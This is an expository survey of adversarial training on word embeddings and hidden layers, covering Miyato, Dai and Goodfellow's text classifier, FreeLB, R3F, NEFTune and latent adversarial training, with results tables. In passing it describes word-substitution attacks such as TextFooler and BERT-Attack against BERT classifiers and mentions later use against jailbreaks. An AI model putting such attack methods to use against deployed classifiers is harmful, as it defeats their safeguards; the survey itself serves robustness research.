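# Adversarial training on embeddings and hidden layers before its use in language model safety

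## Word embeddings: Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow's text classifier (2016)

Adversarial training is a method of making neural networks more reliable. It computes small changes to the data that raise the network's error as much as possible, and trains the network to give the right output despite them. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, changing the pixels. From 2013 on, some applied the changes inside the network instead. Since 2024, others have used that variant on language models to counter jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse) and other harmful behaviour. The earlier work mostly had a different purpose, and its first main case is a movie review classifier.

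### Adversarial perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. They called the changed pictures adversarial examples. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. When they added random noise to handwritten digits until the digits were hard to read, a classifier still got about half of them right, but it got none right when they made much smaller adversarial changes.

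A network's loss measures how wrong its output is. For a classifier, it is usually −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the right label. Ordinary training computes how the loss varies with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, which is how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens. A step along that gradient is an adversarial perturbation, and a bound, written ε, limits its size. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a single step as large as the bound allows. They argued that such a small perturbation is enough because networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so thousands of tiny changes that push the same way add up to a large one.

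A stronger attack takes several smaller steps and pulls the perturbation back inside the bound after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to train image classifiers, and wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

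Here θ is the weights, x the input, y its label, δ the perturbation and L the loss. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds δ, and the outer minimization is the training, which adjusts θ.

A language model takes words or pieces of words as input. It looks up an embedding for each, a vector of real numbers, and then passes the embeddings through hidden layers, whose values are called activations. One can add δ to the input, the embeddings or the activations, though adding it to the input is awkward for text.

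### Why text was a problem

A classifier with a vocabulary of K words receives each word as a one-hot vector, which has K entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0. Adding 0.01 to an entry produces a vector that doesn't represent any word. The smallest valid change replaces one word with another, which may alter the meaning, and small gradient steps can't connect the two words because the vectors between them don't represent words.

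The remaining option is to search for word substitutions. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that a sentence of m words, each with n possible substitutes, has (n+1)^m versions to try. For twenty words and ten substitutes, that is more than 10^20. Practical methods search greedily and are still slow. When Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on movie reviews, plain training took 79 minutes, training with perturbed embeddings about 160, and training with word substitutions about 1,500.

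Word embeddings are continuous, so one can shift them by any amount in any direction and compute the gradient by backpropagation. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) therefore applied the perturbation to the embeddings in *Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They knew of no earlier work that had used adversarial training to improve a text model. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017 as *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*.

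### The adversarial loss

Take a text of T words and join its embeddings end to end into one long vector s. The classifier gives the right label y a probability p(y | s, θ). The perturbation is then

r = −ε g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of log p(y | s, θ) with respect to s

and ‖g‖ is the ordinary length of g. The minus sign is there because g points towards a higher probability of the right label. Dividing by ‖g‖ and multiplying by ε makes r exactly as long as the bound allows. The bound covers the whole text at once, so the words on which the prediction depends most receive most of the perturbation.

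The adversarial loss is the average of −log p(y | s + r, θ) over the labelled examples, and training minimises it together with the ordinary loss. The perturbation r also depends on the weights θ, but Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow treated it as a constant because earlier work had found that this gave the best results. They computed r in one step per example, whereas FreeLB, a 2019 method for pretrained language models, takes several.

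For example, suppose a text consists of one word with embedding (0.2, 0.1), and a logistic classifier has weights (3, 4). The score is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.0, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.73 for the right label. The gradient of the log-probability points in the same direction as the weights, so g/‖g‖ is (0.6, 0.8). With ε = 0.3, the perturbation is (−0.18, −0.24), which moves the embedding to (0.02, −0.14). The score falls to 0.06 − 0.56 = −0.5 and the probability of the right label to 0.38, so the classification is now wrong. An equally long step at right angles to the weights, (0.24, −0.18), moves the embedding to (0.44, −0.08) and leaves the score at 1.32 − 0.32 = 1.0.

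### Embedding normalisation

Scaling up the embeddings can make such perturbations harmless. If we multiply every embedding in the toy case by ten and divide the weights by ten, the classifier gives the same predictions as before, but a step of length 0.3 now lowers the score only from 1.0 to 0.85. Training could therefore reach a low adversarial loss by letting the embeddings grow, without improving the classifier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already seen activations grow in this way when they perturbed hidden layers.

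Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow normalised each embedding by subtracting the mean embedding and dividing the result by the standard deviation, with both weighted by how often each word occurs in the training text. This keeps the embeddings at a fixed scale throughout training, so the model cannot make a perturbation of size ε relatively smaller by enlarging them.

Normalising the embeddings may not be necessary in practice. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, used the same two losses but left out normalisation because accuracy had dropped with it in their first experiments. Both losses still gave clear gains.

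### The virtual adversarial loss

The adversarial loss needs a label for every text, and labels are expensive. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had devised a variant that does without them. Here the perturbation is the one that most changes the classifier's own prediction, whatever that prediction is, and the loss penalises the change:

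KL[ p(· | s, θ) ‖ p(· | s + r, θ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The formula doesn't use the label y, so the average can include unlabelled texts as well as labelled ones.

Finding r is harder than before. At r = 0 the two distributions coincide and the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction to follow. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues therefore used a second-order approximation. Near zero, the divergence is roughly ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives at r = 0. Among vectors of length ε, this is largest along H's dominant eigenvector, the direction in which the divergence curves most sharply. Computing H would take far too long, so they used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector d by H and rescales the result,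 converging on the dominant eigenvector. This requires only the product Hd. The gradient of the divergence at a tiny offset along d approximates that product, up to a scale factor that the rescaling removes. One round was enough in their experiments.

For text, the method draws a small random vector d, computes the gradient g of KL[ p(· | s, θ) ‖ p(· | s + d, θ) ] at s + d, and sets r = ε g/‖g‖. In the toy case, r lies along the same line as before, through (0.6, 0.8), but the random start determines which way it points, because without a label neither direction counts as the wrong one.

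The classifier can learn from its own predictions on unlabelled examples. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, a longer account of the method, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) use the current prediction as a "virtual" label in place of the missing one, and argue that it should be close to the true label when there are plenty of labelled examples. The loss is high wherever a small change to the input flips the prediction, as happens when the boundary between two classes runs through a cluster of similar examples. Unlabelled examples help show where these clusters are, so lowering the loss on them moves the boundary into regions with fewer examples and leaves the whole cluster with one label.

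### Results

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates an internal state as it goes. They first trained it to predict the next word on labelled and unlabelled text together, then trained it to classify. The baseline had the same pretraining and used dropout on the embeddings, which randomly sets some of their values to zero, so the new losses were compared with a classifier that was already well regularized. For each method they tuned the dropout rate and, where it applied, ε on held-out data.

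They tested on five datasets: movie reviews from IMDB, Amazon reviews of electronics (Elec), one-sentence movie reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, Wikipedia pages sorted by category (DBpedia) and Reuters news sorted by topic (RCV1). IMDB has 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 25,000 for testing and 50,000 without labels. The table gives error rates on the IMDB test set, alongside those from a reimplementation in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018).

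| Training method | Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow | Sato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39% | 7.05% |
| Random noise, labelled text | 7.20% | 6.74% |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled text | 6.78% | 6.44% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% | 6.12% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% | 5.69% |

The best earlier result was 5.94%, from a more elaborate model that read each review in both directions. Using both losses together gave 6.09%, slightly worse than the virtual loss alone.

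The rows for random noise are the control. Adding noise to the data is a much older way to regularize a network, and Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow wanted to show that adversarial training does more than that. On labelled text, random noise lowered the error rate by 0.19 percentage points and adversarial perturbations lowered it by 1.18. The toy case helps explain the difference. A step at right angles to the gradient has no effect there, and in a space of many dimensions nearly every random step is nearly at right angles to the gradient. An average IMDB review has 239 words with 256 numbers each, so s has about 61,000 dimensions. A random step of length 5 (a value of ε that worked well for both losses) typically moves s only about 0.02 along the gradient, while an adversarial step of the same length moves it the full 5.

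Random noise helped more when it was also applied to unlabelled text. It then reduced the error rate by 0.61 points, about two fifths of the 1.48-point reduction from the virtual adversarial loss, and the proportion in the reimplementation is similar. So a fair part of the gain came from training the model to make stable predictions on extra text, and the rest came from choosing the direction of the perturbation carefully.

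Sachan and colleagues separated the two more cleanly by using a network with pretrained word embeddings but no language-model pretraining. Its baseline error on IMDB was 6.43%. The adversarial loss reduced this to 5.96%, and the virtual adversarial loss reduced it to 5.98% using labelled text only. Adding unlabelled text reduced the error with the virtual adversarial loss to 5.52%, though that text included the test reviews with their labels removed. Both losses therefore helped without language-model pretraining, and by about the same amount when only labelled text was used.

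The virtual adversarial loss also cut the error on three of the other datasets, from 6.24% to 5.54% on Elec, from 7.40% to 7.05% on RCV1 and from 0.90% to 0.76% on DBpedia, which has no unlabelled text.

Rotten Tomatoes was the exception. The adversarial loss reduced error there from a baseline of 17.9% to 16.8%, but the virtual loss alone raised it to 19.1%. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow guessed that the labelled sentences were too few and too short, with about 9,600 of them averaging 20 words, against 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. The virtual loss then outweighed the ordinary one, so the model learned to give stable answers more than correct ones. This is consistent with the argument that virtual labels can be trusted only when real ones are plentiful. Sachan and colleagues saw something similar on IMDB, where accuracy fell sharply once unlabelled reviews far outnumbered labelled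 ones.

But when Sato and colleagues ran the same method on Rotten Tomatoes with the same number of unlabelled reviews, the error fell from 17.36% to 14.26%. The imbalance therefore can't fully explain the earlier failure, and some detail of the tuning probably mattered as well.

### "Good" and "bad"

The training also changed the embeddings. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good". A network pretrained to predict words naturally places the two close together because they fit into the same sentences, but this is unhelpful for telling praise from complaint. "Bad" was the sixth nearest neighbour after training with random noise, the 19th after adversarial training and the 21st after virtual adversarial training. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow argue that if a small perturbation can turn "good" into "bad", it can reverse the meaning of a review, so training against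 such perturbations pushes the two words apart.

The effect may depend partly on the baseline. In Sachan and colleagues' network, ordinary training alone removed "bad" from the ten nearest neighbours of "good".

### Regularization and not defence

Adversarial training had served both to protect image classifiers against attackers and to regularize them, which means improving their accuracy on unseen data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reported that it cut a network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and a smaller network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

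Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow proposed their method exclusively as regularization, "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". A perturbed embedding corresponds to no word, so an attacker could not enter it as text and presumably has no access to the embedding layer. The researchers measured error on ordinary test text and ran no attacks with altered wording.

Sato and colleagues checked which vocabulary word lay closest to the direction of each perturbation, and the matches made no sense. In a sentence that wrongly used "practise" for "play", the closest match to the perturbation of "practise" was "UNFORTUNETELY". They then allowed only perturbations built from directions towards nearby real words, and the error on IMDB stayed practically the same, at 6.08% compared with 6.12% without the restriction. They could turn these restricted perturbations back into text. In one case, replacing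 "this" with "that" in a scathing review made a trained classifier label it positive.

Altinisik and colleagues tested BERT with four attacks that substitute words and found that training on perturbed embeddings gave no consistent protection. Training with three PGD steps on the embeddings gave the highest accuracy on ordinary reviews of all the methods they compared, 93.80% on IMDB against 93.49% for plain BERT. But the attacks on IMDB succeeded 66.2% of the time on average, against 63.8% for plain BERT. On a second set of movie reviews, the averages were 60.5% with this training and 62.0% for plain BERT. Training on actual word substitutions lowered the success rate on IMDB to as little as 49.2%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews.

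The averages combine attacks with opposite results. A2T, which uses the loss gradient at the embeddings to choose which word to replace, succeeded less often on IMDB against the embedding-trained model (43.0%) than against plain BERT (59.5%). TextFooler, which chooses words by deleting them and measuring how the score changes, succeeded more often against the embedding-trained model (94.7%) than against plain BERT (80.6%). The perturbation bound in these runs was very small, 0.003, and a larger one might have protected more.

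## Fine-tuning pretrained language models: FreeLB (2019)

By 2019, most researchers built text classifiers by fine-tuning a large model that had already been trained on a great deal of text, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa. Fine-tuning continues the model's training briefly on labelled examples of one task. A large model can easily overfit a few thousand examples, so fine-tuning was an obvious place to try adversarial training as regularization.

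*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) began with a difference between vision and language. In vision, adversarial training had lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, two standard image collections. In language, it seemed to raise that accuracy, both in Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow's classifier and in later work on machine translation. The difference may partly come from how researchers chose the bound ε. In vision they usually set it to the size of the attack they wanted to withstand, while Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow tuned it for accuracy. Zhu and colleagues did not try to explain the difference, but studied whether the gain would carry over to much stronger language models and how to get it with little computation.

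### The algorithm

FreeLB stands for "free large-batch". Let X be the embeddings of a text and δ a perturbation of the same shape. The bound ε limits the length of δ over the whole text, as in the 2016 method, but the embeddings are not normalised. With K = 3 steps, training on a batch goes as follows:

1. Draw a random δ₀, with a length of about 0.58ε.
2. Run the model on X + δ₀ and backpropagate the loss. This gives a gradient for the weights, which the algorithm saves, and a gradient g for the perturbation. Add α g/‖g‖ to δ₀, where α is the step size, and if the result is longer than ε, shrink it to ε. This gives δ₁.
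3. Do the same at X + δ₁, which gives a second weight gradient and δ₂.
4. Run the model on X + δ₂ and save a third weight gradient.
5. Average the three weight gradients and update the weights once.

Saving the weight gradients takes very little extra computation, because backpropagation already has to pass through every layer to get from the loss to the embeddings. Plain PGD training uses only the weight gradient at the final perturbation, while FreeLB uses the gradients from all K steps. FreeLB is "free" only compared with PGD, since it still takes about K times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

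Averaging the gradients amounts to minimising

(1/K) [ L(θ, X + δ₀, y) + … + L(θ, X + δ_{K−1}, y) ]

over the training examples. Ordinary training would make the same update on a batch K times as large, with K perturbed copies of each text, though the copies add no new texts. The model therefore also trains on the milder perturbations along the path, whereas PGD trains it only on the last one. Zhu and colleagues argued that a model which gives stable answers at several distances from an example should generalise better than one trained at a single distance.

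FreeAT, an earlier method for images, also uses the weight gradients, but it updates the weights after every step, so each perturbation is computed from a gradient for weights that have since changed. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the weights fixed until all K steps are done.

Dropout causes a similar problem because it disables a new random set of units on each pass, so every step would attack a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore drew one set, or mask, and reused it for all K steps. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical, the median score was 67.57 with ordinary fine-tuning, 69.31 with FreeLB and fresh masks, and 71.12 with FreeLB and a reused mask.

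The perturbations were less adversarial than the description suggests. For CoLA, the published settings are a bound of ε = 0.2, a step size of α = 0.025 and K = 3 steps. The random starting perturbation has a length of about 0.115, and the two gradient steps that affect training add at most 0.05, so the perturbation never reaches the bound. Most of its length is random noise, though the gradient steps may still have the larger effect.

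### Accuracy

The main test was GLUE, a collection of nine language understanding tasks. FreeLB raised the overall test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The RoBERTa entry was an ensemble of seven models for each task. The human score on the leaderboard was 87.1, so there was little room for improvement.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's test accuracy from 64.44% to 65.36%. Zhu and colleagues also reported 67.75%, a record at the time, with a model trained on additional question sets. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, a single RoBERTa model trained with FreeLB scored 72.2% on the test set, compared with a published 72.1% without FreeLB.

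The gains look larger on GLUE's development sets, the labelled data researchers use to check their models. Fine-tuning results vary with the random seed, so Zhu and colleagues reported the median of five runs. Hua, Li and colleagues later compared FreeLB with their own method in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022), reporting means over 25 seeds. The table gives both sets of results for RoBERTa-large, with the spread across seeds in brackets. Models must judge whether one sentence follows from another in RTE, whether two sentences mean the same thing in MRPC, and how similar two sentences are in STS-B.

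| Task | Ordinary, Zhu and colleagues | FreeLB, Zhu and colleagues | Ordinary, Hua and colleagues | FreeLB, Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 85.61 (1.7) | 88.13 (1.2) | 80.99 (2.96) | 82.85 (2.35) |
| MRPC | 90.69 (0.5) | 91.42 (0.7) | 88.51 (0.90) | 89.67 (0.59) |
| CoLA | 67.57 (1.3) | 71.12 (0.9) | 65.27 (1.95) | 64.88 (1.17) |
| STS-B | 92.20 (0.2) | 92.67 (0.08) | 91.29 (0.40) | 91.85 (0.18) |

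The gains on RTE and MRPC held up with more seeds, but the gain on CoLA, the largest of all, did not. It had already shrunk to 0.2 points on the GLUE test set, where the RoBERTa ensemble scored 68.0 with FreeLB and 67.8 without it. Zhu and colleagues picked the best ε, α and K for each task, and if they did so on the development sets, their development scores would be somewhat inflated. The gain on STS-B is also doubtful, because Hua and colleagues report 91.99 for ordinary fine-tuning in another table, which is higher than the FreeLB score.

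With BERT-large, Hua and colleagues found that FreeLB improved the mean on all four tasks, including CoLA, where it rose from 60.54 to 63.42. FreeLB probably improves fine-tuning on small datasets, but the gain depends on the model and the task and is often no larger than the spread between seeds.

### Robustness in embedding space

Zhu and colleagues also reported that FreeLB made models more robust. Their measure was the largest increase in loss that they could cause near an example by perturbing its embeddings:

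max over δ, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, X + δ, y) − L(θ, X, y)

They searched for the maximum with 2,000 steps of PGD and used only examples that all the models classified correctly. On RTE, the median increase was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ after ordinary fine-tuning, 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ after PGD training and 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ after FreeLB. FreeLB also had the lowest median on CoLA and MRPC.

A median can be small even when a few examples are very fragile, and those are the examples an attacker would look for. In this comparison, the standard deviations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than most of the medians. For ordinary fine-tuning on RTE, the median is about 0.0005 and the standard deviation is about 1.5, so a few examples must be far more fragile than the rest.

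The accuracies of these models only partly support Zhu and colleagues' interpretation of the results, that robustness in embedding space goes together with accuracy. On MRPC, the ordinary model was the least robust but the most accurate, at 91.67% against 91.17% for both PGD and FreeLB. On CoLA, the PGD model's loss rose about twenty times as much as the ordinary model's, but it scored higher.

### Word substitutions

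None of this measures resistance to altered text. Zhu and colleagues argued that their adversary was "strictly stronger" than one that edits words, because it can change embeddings in ways that no edit could. But its perturbations are bounded, and replacing a word moves its embedding all the way to that of the new word, which may be further than ε. The bound also covers the whole text, so replacing more words makes the perturbation larger. If an attacker replaces twenty words and each embedding moves by a distance d, the perturbation has length √20 × d, or about 4.5d. A model could therefore withstand every perturbation within the bound and still fail when an attacker replaces a few words with synonyms.

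Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) made a related objection in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. A ball around a word large enough to hold all its synonyms also takes in a lot of unrelated space, which makes training needlessly hard, while a small ball leaves some synonyms out. They instead restricted each perturbed embedding to weighted averages of the word and its synonyms.

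They tested this on LSTM classifiers of IMDB movie reviews, using an attack that evolves combinations of synonyms. The ordinary classifier was 1.0% accurate on the attacked reviews. Training in the style of Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow raised this to 20.1%, and training on the synonym regions raised it to 79.0%. However, the synonym-region training used the same list of synonyms as the attack.

Li, Xu and colleagues removed that advantage in *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), which compared eleven defences for BERT. They also limited attacks to replacing at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review, or 30% in an item from AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms.

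| Training method | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Synonym regions | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB, no bound and more steps | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

FreeLB gave some protection, and the synonym regions gave less without the attacker's list. Li and colleagues got much more protection from FreeLB by removing the bound and taking more steps, without lowering clean accuracy. Under BERT-Attack, however, which uses BERT to suggest substitutes, adversarial accuracy on AG News fell from 43.9% with standard FreeLB to 41.8% without the bound.

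The size of the bound helps explain why Altinisik and colleagues, who used a bound of 0.003, found no consistent protection from training on embeddings. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler attacks rose from 30.5% with a bound of 0.01 to 36.1% with 0.1 and 45.8% with 1. Zhu and colleagues used bounds of 0.15 to 0.6 on most GLUE tasks. The FreeLB row in the table is close to the result for 0.01, so it may understate what their settings would achieve.

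Training with five steps gave the highest clean accuracy, but adversarial accuracy kept improving up to thirty. Even the best version lost nearly half its accuracy under attack. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports a similar figure for standard FreeLB on IMDB, 28.9% under TextFooler, but a much higher one on AG News, 49.9%. The results therefore depend a good deal on how researchers set up the attack.

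### Random noise instead of an adversary

FreeLB was one of several such methods. SMART, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2019, penalises the change in the model's prediction under the worst perturbation it can find, much as the virtual adversarial loss does. It also limits how much each update can change the model. ALUM, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies a virtual adversarial loss during both pretraining and fine-tuning.

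The main challenge to all of them came from Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*. Their method, R3F, keeps SMART's penalty but drops the search for the worst perturbation. It adds random noise z to the embeddings and minimises

L(θ, X, y) + λ KL_S[ p(· | X) ‖ p(· | X + z) ]

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and KL_S is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. If a backward pass costs as much as two forward passes, ordinary fine-tuning costs 3 units per batch, R3F 4, and FreeLB or SMART at least 6.

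Aghajanyan and colleagues reported that R3F matched or beat the adversarial methods on GLUE, but they did not run FreeLB themselves. Their main table compares the best of ten R3F runs with FreeLB's published medians of five runs. On CoLA, R3F's best run scored 71.2 and its median run 70.6, against FreeLB's median of 71.1. On SST-2, a set of movie review sentences, R3F's best was 97.0 and its median 96.2, against 96.8 for FreeLB. R3F's median was higher on MNLI, a large sentence-pair task, at 91.1 against 90.6. The two methods' medians are about even overall, which still favours R3F because it needs less computation.

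"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" attributes R3F's gains to reducing representational collapse. A pretrained model's activations hold information that is useful for many tasks, and fine-tuning on one task can destroy some of it. The paper measures this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2, freezing it, and training a single linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning did worst on these tasks, SMART did better, and R3F or a close variant did best. When a model was fine-tuned on several tasks in turn, it also lost less of what it had learned from the first task if R3F was used. These results show that the penalty preserves information, but not that the preserved information raised the GLUE scores. The tests did not include FreeLB.

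It is also unclear how much the noise contributed. Each number in z had a scale of only 10⁻⁵. RoBERTa-large uses 1,024 numbers for each word piece, so for a text of thirty word pieces, the whole perturbation would be about 0.002 long, roughly a hundredth of FreeLB's bounds or less. The KL divergence shrinks with the square of that length, so the noise should barely change the prediction. The GLUE runs also used dropout, and if the clean and noisy passes had different dropout masks, the penalty would mostly have measured the effect of dropout.

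Later comparisons were less favourable to R3F. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022) tested it on BERT-large in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, which presented a rival method. R3F beat well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning on six of thirteen tasks, tied on two and lost on five. Adding noise to the embeddings without the penalty did better than R3F on eleven of the thirteen. Razdaibiedina and colleagues left out FreeLB on the grounds that R3F had already outperformed it, so this study doesn't settle the matter either.

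Hua and colleagues compared FreeLB with random noise on BERT-large. Gaussian noise alone hardly helped, moving the mean score from 70.13 to 70.62 on RTE and from 60.54 to 60.18 on CoLA, while FreeLB reached 71.87 and 63.42. But random noise combined with a penalty on the resulting change in every layer's output reached 73.31 and 63.35. So choosing the perturbation's direction adversarially helped when the model trained on the ordinary loss, as it had in Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow's noise control, but random noise did about as well once the penalty was added. With RoBERTa-large, FreeLB did better than noise with the penalty on RTE and MRPC and slightly worse on CoLA and STS-B.

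Random noise also worked for training chatbots. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) added it to the embeddings while fine-tuning language models to follow instructions. With one training set, GPT-4 preferred LLaMA-2-7B's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 64.7% of the time, up from 29.8% without the noise. The answers also became almost three times as long, and language models used as judges tend to reward length, but asking a model trained without noise for longer answers recovered only about half of the gain in a similar test. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. In a direct comparison on LLaMA-1-7B, with ChatGPT as the judge, ordinary fine-tuning scored 62.3%, FreeLB 63.5% and random noise 67.5%. Tom Goldstein, one of FreeLB's inventors, also co-wrote *NEFTune*.

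Researchers still use perturbations to improve training, though not always on embeddings. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) adds noise, such as misspellings, to the text of the instructions. Models with about 70 billion parameters often became more accurate even on clean instructions, while the gains for models with 7 or 8 billion were inconsistent. *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (2026) applies perturbations in reinforcement learning for language models. Its rationale is close to FreeLB's, that averaging the objective over small perturbations should make a model less dependent on sharp, brittle regions of the loss.

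## Hidden layers in image classifiers: Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019)

Pixels are continuous, so image researchers could perturb the input directly instead of looking for a substitute, as text researchers had to. Some perturbed hidden layers anyway, at first hoping for better regularization and later for a stronger defence.

### Early experiments

The idea is as old as adversarial training. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They kept a separate pool of perturbed outputs for each layer, used it to train all the layers above, and regularly replaced part of it to keep up with the changing weights. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone and about 1.3% for dropout. They saw an improvement only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer, and perturbing the higher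 layers seemed to help more than perturbing the input or the lower layers. But these were early observations from a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and their method of finding perturbations was too slow for large experiments.

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called the evidence on hidden layers inconsistent. The 2013 network had sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. When activations had no upper limit, networks made them so large that perturbations were small by comparison, and perturbing the input usually worked better. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow later prevented the same problem in embeddings by normalising them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also tried rotating the vector of activations, because a rotation changes long and short vectors by the same proportion. Networks trained successfully this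 way, but the regularising effect was much weaker than that of perturbing the input.

Perturbing the last hidden layer caused underfitting. A network can resist a perturbation only if the layers above the perturbed one are flexible enough to give a constant output around each training example and different outputs for different examples. The last hidden layer has only a linear layer above it, which can't do this.

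Sankaranarayanan, Chellappa and colleagues (2018) made the approach fast enough for large networks in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*. Their method saves the sign of the gradient that backpropagation already computes at each layer, multiplies it by ε, and adds the result to that layer's activations for the next batch of images. Each image receives a perturbation computed for another image, usually of a different class, and training needs no extra passes.

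Accuracy on ordinary images rose in every network they tried. A 56-layer network improved from 68.2% to 71.4% on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes. AlexNet, an older network, improved from 56.1% to 59.2% on ImageNet. Perturbing deeper layers again helped more. In one CIFAR-10 network, perturbing only the earliest layers raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.5%, and extending the perturbations to the deeper layers raised it to 91.3%.

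A perturbation borrowed from another image cut the accuracy of a network without adversarial training from 92.4% to 21.7% at ε = 0.1, even though it pushes away from that other image's label. A one-step attack on the input with the same ε reduced accuracy to 41.6%. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues applied the borrowed gradients to the input alone, accuracy barely changed, so the damage came from perturbing many layers together.

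The method worked better as regularization than as a defence. On CIFAR-10, it reached 91.2% clean accuracy, compared with 88.7% for one-step adversarial training on the input. Under a one-step attack with ε = 0.1, it kept 68.4% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for adversarial training on the input and 34.7% for ordinary training.

### Fragile hidden layers

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) wanted a better defence, and named their method latent adversarial training (LAT). Some later papers cite the work as Singh et al. because a preprint lists the authors in a different order.

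They started with classifiers that PGD training had already made fairly robust, and tested whether the hidden layers were robust too. One can split a network f at any hidden layer and write it as

f(x) = g(h(x))

where h is the part up to that layer and g is the rest. An ordinary attack looks for a δ that makes f(x + δ) wrong. Kumari and colleagues looked for a δ that makes g(h(x) + δ) wrong.

This requires a bound for the activations, which have no natural scale. Pixels do have one, because we can see when a picture has changed. Kumari and colleagues therefore attacked the input, measured how far the activations moved, and set the bound in proportion to the average shift:

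ε ∝ average over x of ‖h(x_adv) − h(x)‖_∞

Here x_adv is the attacked image, and the norm is the largest change in any single activation.

On every dataset, the PGD-trained networks were less accurate under attacks on hidden layers than under attacks on the input. Accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then recovered somewhat when the attack targeted the last few layers.

The way they set the bound probably explains part of this result. An attack on the input moves one activation by the full amount and the others by less. An attack on the hidden layer can move all of them by about that much, in any combination, so it can produce roughly the same activations as the input attack and many more. Many of the resulting activations may not correspond to any image, just as most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text.

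Another of their experiments supports this reading. They tried to turn the weakness into an attack on images by finding a hidden perturbation that fooled g and then looking for a small change to the image that would produce it. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy was 47.46% under this attack and 47.41% under ten-step PGD. On MNIST, the new attack was slightly stronger, with accuracy at 90.78% compared with 92.52% under PGD. If small changes to an image could produce the most damaging hidden perturbations, the attack should have beaten PGD easily.

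### The Lipschitz argument

Why should training against such perturbations protect the whole network? Kumari and colleagues argued from Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L_f for which

‖f(x + ν) − f(x)‖ ≤ L_f ‖ν‖

holds for every x and every change ν. It is the most that f can magnify a change to its input. The first part of the network magnifies a change by at most L_h and the second part magnifies the result by at most L_g, so

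L_f ≤ L_g × L_h

Making g less sensitive lowers this upper limit on the sensitivity of f.

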